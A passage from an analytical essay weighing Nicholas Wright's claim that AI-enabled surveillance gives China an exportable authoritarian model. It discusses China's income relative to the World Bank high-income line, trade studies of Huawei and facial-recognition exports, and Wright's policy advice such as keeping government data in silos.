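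The two studies also don't compare precise control with blunt repression, as the modest claim does. A study that did could, for example, look at new businesses or productivity in cities that moved to finer methods and cities that kept the old ones. The claim is still plausible, but when control takes fewer resources, a government may choose to have more of it, and a larger amount of precise control could do as much damage as a smaller amount of blunt repression.

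### China's income as a test

Wright measures success by income per person, and by that measure China is slightly below the World Bank's high-income threshold. Each July the Bank sorts countries by the previous year's gross national income per head, converted to dollars at exchange rates that it smooths over several years. Human Progress gives China's 2025 figure as $14,230, which is 1% below the high-income line of $14,375. China therefore remained an upper-middle-income country in July 2026, and it is not among the six countries that moved up a group in the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026).

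It may not have to wait long. Zhou and Ouyang (2026), in *High-income status seen around corner*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, quoted a Chinese government economist who expected the country to cross within one to two years. The newspaper's own estimate for 2025, which appears in The Daily Star's *China on track to reach high-income status in one to two years*, would already have put China over the line:

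| Income and method | China's income per person | High-income line |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, World Bank | $13,660 | $13,935 |
| 2025, World Bank | $14,230 | $14,375 |
| 2025, China Daily's estimate at current exchange rates | $14,503 | $14,375 |

So the choice of exchange rate alone determined whether China was above the line. Currency movements have mattered before. According to the South China Morning Post's *China has yet to join the ‘rich country’ club*, China went from less than $150 short in 2021 to more than $1,200 short in 2023, as the yuan lost value against the dollar. Statistical revisions can matter even more. Jordan moved up a group in 2026 largely because its statisticians found that the economy was nearly 10% bigger than they had thought.

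The high-income line is also a low bar for "rich". China's income per head is about a sixth of America's, and its output per hour of work remains far below that of high-income countries. Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?* notes that an average can also hide much poverty.

If China does cross the high-income threshold, that will count against the old belief Wright started from, but it won't show that AI was responsible. Much of China's rise came before the AI breakthrough of 2012. Official growth then slowed from nearly 8% that year to about 5% in 2025, while the government was building its surveillance systems. Growth usually slows as countries catch up, so this doesn't show that surveillance hurt the economy. Exports, investment and the move from farms to cities are more obvious explanations for China's rise than AI. Vietnam, another one-party state,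 raised its national income by an average of 10% a year from 2021 to 2025, and the World Bank credits an export-led model.

If China missed the line, the result would be just as ambiguous, since a property slump or an ageing workforce could hold the country back regardless of censorship. Wright's argument would have better support if China's productivity approached that of rich countries while political control tightened, especially in industries that don't sell to the police.

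Wright argues that even if China stalled at middle income, its regime would still hold a formidable system of control. This is probably right, because a country of 1.4 billion people can afford extensive camera surveillance at its present income. But the Soviet Union had a formidable system of control too, so this argument gives up what was new in the 2018 essay, the claim that a controlled society could also grow rich. China could still appeal to other governments, since many of those that might copy it rule much poorer countries, and their leaders could reasonably regard an income of $14,230 a head as success.

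## Whether other countries will adopt the model, and what democracies should do

Talk of a rival order often treats the purchase of Chinese cameras as a political conversion. *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020), by Sheena Chestnut Greitens, quotes a typical example. Adam Schiff, then chairman of the House Intelligence Committee in Washington, told a hearing in May 2019 that such exports gave countries the tools to "emulate Beijing's model of social and political control". At least four different things could be going on:

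- A government buys surveillance equipment, such as cameras with facial recognition.
- It copies a method of control, such as filtering foreign websites or joining up citizens' records.
- It adopts another type of regime, for instance by ending competitive elections.
- It helps to change international rules, such as those on how far a state may control the internet inside its borders.

Wright defines a change in the global order as a change in the institutions that states share or a shift in power between states. A contract for cameras does not by itself cause either. New international rules would change the order most directly. Wright's 2020 report describes a scheme at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, that would have given every connected object a permanent identifier registered with a government. Many experts believe authoritarian states were trying to build surveillance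 into the standard. If they had succeeded, a fragile democracy could have ended up with traceable cars and toasters without choosing China's system. But such standards are voluntary, and Wright accepts that nobody can force them on a powerful democracy.

His distinction between a model and an ideology also matters here. In the 2019 book by Ahmed and colleagues, he cites the political scientist Thomas Christensen, who wrote in 1996 that market reforms had left nationalism as the only ideological glue holding China together. Chinese nationalism is of little use to a ruler in Kenya or Peru, but China's state-led development drew foreign attention after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments can copy parts of such a model, so it may spread more easily than communism did, but copying a part is also weaker evidence of allegiance.

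### Supply, demand and swing states

In Wright's deliberately simple account, the United States, China and Russia each have their own type of regime and compete for influence over swing states, which include much of the developing world. On the supply side, only the United States and China have technology giants, and these increasingly compete in the same emerging markets. Demand comes from rulers who want to develop their countries while keeping control, or who just want control, though their citizens may disagree.

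Wright thinks dual-use devices make adoption much cheaper than it used to be. The Stasi and the KGB needed large, expensive technical machinery, and North Korea employed a vast network of informers. Now people buy smartphones for their own purposes, and the state can use the phones to monitor them. Even people who would oppose a surveillance system may welcome the devices it relies on.

This is right about phones, but phones supply only broad data. Wright himself says a state also needs ground truth data, and many poor countries don't have reliable tax or medical files for most of their people. They would have to build those records first, which takes competent officials and a lot of time.

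Wright also expects swing states to differ in what they can adopt. Former Soviet republics that still have a successor to the KGB could take up Russian methods fairly easily. He thinks a model's appeal is only one influence on a country's choices, alongside relative power, economic interest, old grievances and luck.

### How much of the system can travel

The book's contributors disagreed about whether other countries would adopt the model. Valentin Weber, who studied the export of information controls, thought China was succeeding in exporting them to Africa, Asia, the Middle East and South America. Chinese military intelligence had trained Sri Lankan officials to filter websites. A state-owned company managed a $1.2 billion project in Venezuela that included 30,000 cameras. Private companies such as Huawei, the telecommunications manufacturer, had brought "safe city" camera systems to more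 than 100 cities. Weber considered private companies the keenest exporters because they were after profit.

He gave three reasons for this success. China had shown that a country could control information and still grow quickly, its companies had matured in a huge home market, and rulers who had watched the Iranian protests of 2009 and the Arab Spring wanted protection from similar unrest. Only the first is Wright's argument. A ruler who feared protests and had money would buy from China even if China's economy were stagnant. Rogier Creemers, writing in the same book, found that China's AI and big-data systems were still largely absent abroad, and that the technology it sold in quantity was ordinary telecommunications equipment.

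Jaclyn Kerr's chapter explains why Russia's methods might be easier to copy than China's. Russia let most people post what they liked and then punished some of them. A 2014 law required bloggers with more than 3,000 daily readers to register and follow media regulations. The authorities enforced such laws selectively, so everyone had reason to be careful. Paid commenters and automated accounts drowned out criticism, and hackers with no proven link to the state knocked sites offline. These methods don't require a system like China's Great Firewall, and they suit a hybrid regime that wants to look democratic.

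Kerr warned against treating this as a fixed model, since it came partly from Russia's failure to build anything stricter. When the regulator tried to block the messaging app Telegram in 2018, it temporarily cut off many other sites while Telegram stayed accessible. Russia has since moved closer to China's approach, blocking Facebook and Instagram in 2022. If Russia found its lighter methods insufficient in wartime, governments that copy them may also want stricter ones later.

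James Lewis doubted that China had much to export beyond equipment. He called soft power based on "Xi Jinping thought" a contradiction in terms, and noted that Malaysia's prime minister had described Chinese policy as a new colonialism. His better argument is that AI surveillance works in China because powerful institutions of social control support it, and almost no other country has such institutions or can import them. This fits Minxin Pei's account of a system that depends on informants and party organisations.

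Lewis's argument is strong against the idea that other countries will become small copies of China, but weaker against more limited uses. A few hundred cameras and a loyal police unit may be enough for a president who wants to find the organisers of one protest, even without a party cell in every neighbourhood.

### Who buys, and what they do with it

Steven Feldstein's 2019 survey for the Carnegie Endowment, *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, identified 75 countries using AI surveillance. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, started from the survey's 1,300 references, confirmed 313 trade deals among them, and then searched company websites and news reports for more. This brought the total to 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, only about 15% of the total, followed by the United States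 with 215.

The averages for importing countries among the world's 100 largest economies are surprising:

| Average number of import deals per country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all suppliers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies made more than twice as many deals as autocracies and weak democracies. Beraja and colleagues write that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, but they mean relative to the same countries' imports of other advanced technology, such as robots. Autocracies and weak democracies clearly relied more on China, which supplied about a quarter of their deals and 9% of those made by mature democracies. Each deal counts equally, whether it is a small contract or a national system, and the figures include sales to private companies.

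Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of political unrest. Their purchases had not been rising beforehand, which suggests that the unrest prompted them. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did imports of other advanced technologies from China. The purchases also coincided with a wider decline in political institutions, but this doesn't show that surveillance caused the decline, because a threatened ruler may buy cameras and weaken the courts in the same year.

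*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, a 2025 study by Carter and Carter, examines the effects of 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. It uses data from countries that received no project to estimate how much digital repression each recipient would have had without one. In autocracies, the projects increased surveillance, internet shutdowns, website filtering and the targeting of people for what they had posted, but the study found none of these effects in democracies. Expanding digital infrastructure in general wasn't associated with more repression, which suggests that something particular to Huawei's projects explains the increase.

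This is the best evidence so far that the equipment matters and that how governments use it depends largely on existing institutions. But the data stop in 2017 and cover many kinds of telecommunications projects, so this is evidence about digital repression more than about AI. An average across democracies can also hide bad cases. Stanford CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary of the research, singles out India, a world leader in shutting down the internet. Democracies weakened by their own elected leaders seem more likely to impose shutdowns or monitor the media, though they are unlikely to use Huawei's technology to block websites or arrest people for what they do online.

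Together, the two studies show that governments buy equipment and that some also copy methods. The studies give little reason to think that these purchases turn established democracies into autocracies.

### China as a supplier and as an example

Wright could reply that his argument never depended on other countries adopting the model, since it only has to look plausible to start a contest. This is an empirical claim only if some evidence could count against it. Such evidence would include rulers buying the technology because they fear protest, with no view about whether it can make their countries rich, and autocrats resisting liberalisation for the same reasons as before AI, chiefly that they might lose power.

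Much of the evidence shows governments acting like customers choosing a supplier. Purchases of facial recognition follow unrest, and Carter and Carter found that market size, demand for cheap telecommunications and earlier Chinese aid explained where Huawei's projects went, while the type of regime did not. Their finding doesn't contradict Beraja and colleagues, since a phone network is useful to any government, while facial recognition is especially useful to one that fears unrest.

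Venezuela is the clearest case of China serving as an example. The Chinese company ZTE helped the Venezuelan government build a "fatherland card" that records voting, party membership, social media use, personal finances and medical histories, which is very close to the combined data Wright warned about. A Venezuelan technical adviser later said, "What we saw in China changed everything." The government appears to have used the card to reward loyalists and watch dissidents. But Venezuela's economy was collapsing at the time, so the country copied the model's control without the prosperity that was supposed to make the model new.

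American analysts have argued over whether China intends to spread its system. *Stemming the Flow* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the exports as part of a strategy to let other governments reproduce aspects of the party's rule. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, objected that subsidising and selling the technology isn't the same as a dedicated effort to remake other countries. Wright's claim depends more on what buyers believe than on what China intends, and neither trade study measured those beliefs. Ministers citing China's success with AI to defend their refusal to liberalise would be good evidence for his claim.

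AI seems likely to help existing autocracies last longer, because cheaper repression reduces the pressure on autocrats to liberalise, whatever they think of China. This is a weaker claim than Wright's, since it doesn't require a rival model or a contest between systems.

### Wright's advice to democracies

In his 2018 essay, Wright argues that democracies should start at home by strictly limiting domestic surveillance, breaking up and regulating technology giants, and funding public service broadcasting. He would also stop companies from exploiting customers' medical records and let governments use linked personal data only in a few circumstances, such as counterterrorism.

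These are reasonable policies for a democracy whether or not it has an authoritarian rival. But breaking up the giants fits poorly with his account of the competition, since he says only they can match China's companies in the swing states. Smaller companies might serve those markets just as well, but he doesn't argue this. By 2020 he was advising civil society to work with big technology companies where possible.

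His most distinctive proposal is to keep data in silos. In his 2020 report, Wright calls it dangerous to follow the usual advice of the World Bank and management writers, which is to break silos down so that departments can share what they know. He thinks democracies should divide data for the same reason they divide power among branches of government, even though dividing power slows decisions. A tax office can do its job without free access to genetic records. Separation also limits the harm from thefts like the one in which Chinese hackers took intimate data on about 22 million people from the US government's personnel office. Agencies could still share data case by case, with permission.

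Wright's proposal follows directly from his account of how predictive control works, but it has drawbacks that he plays down. Taiwan, one of the successes in the pandemic essay that Majalla reprinted, did well partly because it had joined health databases to travel records. Yet the same essay says that democracies should not routinely add immigration data to public health data. A time limit on emergency sharing might reconcile Taiwan's approach with this rule, and Wright does want health data deleted once it is no longer needed.

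For swing states, he proposed aid to build digital networks and write the laws to govern them. Donors would use the resulting access to stop governments from linking data, and would promote international norms on privacy. In 2020 he added that fragile democracies need an alternative to both a borderless internet and China's closed one. He called this alternative democratic digital sovereignty, meaning that an accountable state controls how companies store and move its citizens' data, while the law also protects citizens from the state. But a ruler who wants surveillance can refuse aid with such conditions and buy networks elsewhere.

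Limits on sales would address that more directly. Brookings' *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, which presents an earlier version of the research by Beraja and colleagues, recommends regulating AI as a product whose harms reach beyond the buyer and seller. In the 2019 book, Robert Morgus urged Washington to restrict American and allied companies' sales of surveillance tools to authoritarian governments. About 85% of the recorded deals came from outside China, so such rules could matter a great deal, though Chinese companies would pick up some of the lost business.

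### Pushing back without escalation

Wright's last piece of advice was to prepare to push back against the authoritarian powers themselves. He saw that their vast control systems would be tempting targets for disruption, but that attacking them could be dangerous. In the book he imagines a crisis ten years later in which someone switches off the systems that govern a major Chinese city such as Chongqing. China's leaders are widely thought to put the survival of their regime first, so they might see this as an attempt to overthrow them. They could then respond on a very large scale to an operation that American planners regarded as limited.

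Rachel Esplin Odell's argument that the Chinese Communist Party is insecure gives a further reason for caution. The party has staked its legitimacy on economic growth, needs painful reforms to keep growth going, and fears that failure could bring it down. Western observers who mistake its repression for strength see China's trade deals and development loans as part of a plan to overturn the international order. Odell writes that policies based on this view weaken the moderates in Beijing and help hardliners. She recommended trade agreements that include China and competition over development aid in which both sides could gain.

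Odell is persuasive about motives, and Wright partly agrees, since he accepts that Beijing may see its internet diplomacy as defensive. But the exports can still do harm. If Carter and Carter are right, Huawei's projects increased repression in autocracies, whatever Beijing intended. An insecure party also has reason to want fewer democracies criticising it. Odell's objection is strongest against disrupting China's internal systems, because a government that already fears collapse is most likely to overreact.

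Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a more forceful strategy in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by denying rivals advanced chips. The coalition would use this lead for military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it, much like the aid Wright proposed for swing states. The main difference is that Amodei expected AI itself to determine the balance of power, perhaps soon, while Wright expected digital authoritarian states to last for a while and gave priority to restraint at home. Amodei's January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" moves closer to Wright by calling for firm limits on AI-enabled mass surveillance within democracies. Anthropic stands to gain from restrictions on Chinese competitors, which is a reason to examine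 the case for them carefully but not to dismiss it.

### Whether democratic traditions will hold

Wright was guardedly optimistic about established democracies. He thought countries with strong traditions of liberty would probably take the technology in one direction and countries without them in another. His main example was Total Information Awareness, an American project of the early 2000s to combine medical, financial and other data. Congress cut off its funding after protests from the press and civil liberties groups, although some of the work continued out of public view.

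Democratic traditions have not kept AI surveillance out of democracies. Feldstein's survey found it in 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies, probably in part because democracies are richer. But Wright's optimism is about how democracies use the technology, and Carter and Carter's result for democracies supports him on that point.

Akbari and Murakami Wood (2025), in *Towards a Critical Political Economy of Surveillance and Digital Authoritarianism*, think that dividing the world into rival powers understates the danger inside democracies. They cite research that traced surveillance technology in five African countries to suppliers in the United States, France, Germany, Israel and Italy as well as China. They also regard large platform companies as themselves authoritarian, with power concentrated in a few owners, and cite Elon Musk's role in Donald Trump's second government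 as a case of such power entering the state.

Calling a company authoritarian because its owner is powerful uses the word too loosely. Akbari and Murakami Wood insist that an authoritarian system needs authoritarian ideas, practices and infrastructure together, and they reject the view that liberal and authoritarian government can't be told apart. But they have found a real gap in Wright's argument. He reassures readers that governments have brought powerful companies under control before, citing Theodore Roosevelt's campaign against monopolies, but that precedent is less reassuring when the company's owner is helping to run the government.

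American policy on data has since moved against Wright's advice. In March 2025 Trump signed an executive order on "eliminating information silos", directing federal agencies to share unclassified records more freely to find waste and fraud. The next month the tax service agreed to help immigration officers locate people through their tax records. The democracy whose traditions Wright trusted most was now using ground truth data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. A federal judge blocked the transfers that November, as Wright expected courts to do, but the agencies had already begun combining the data.
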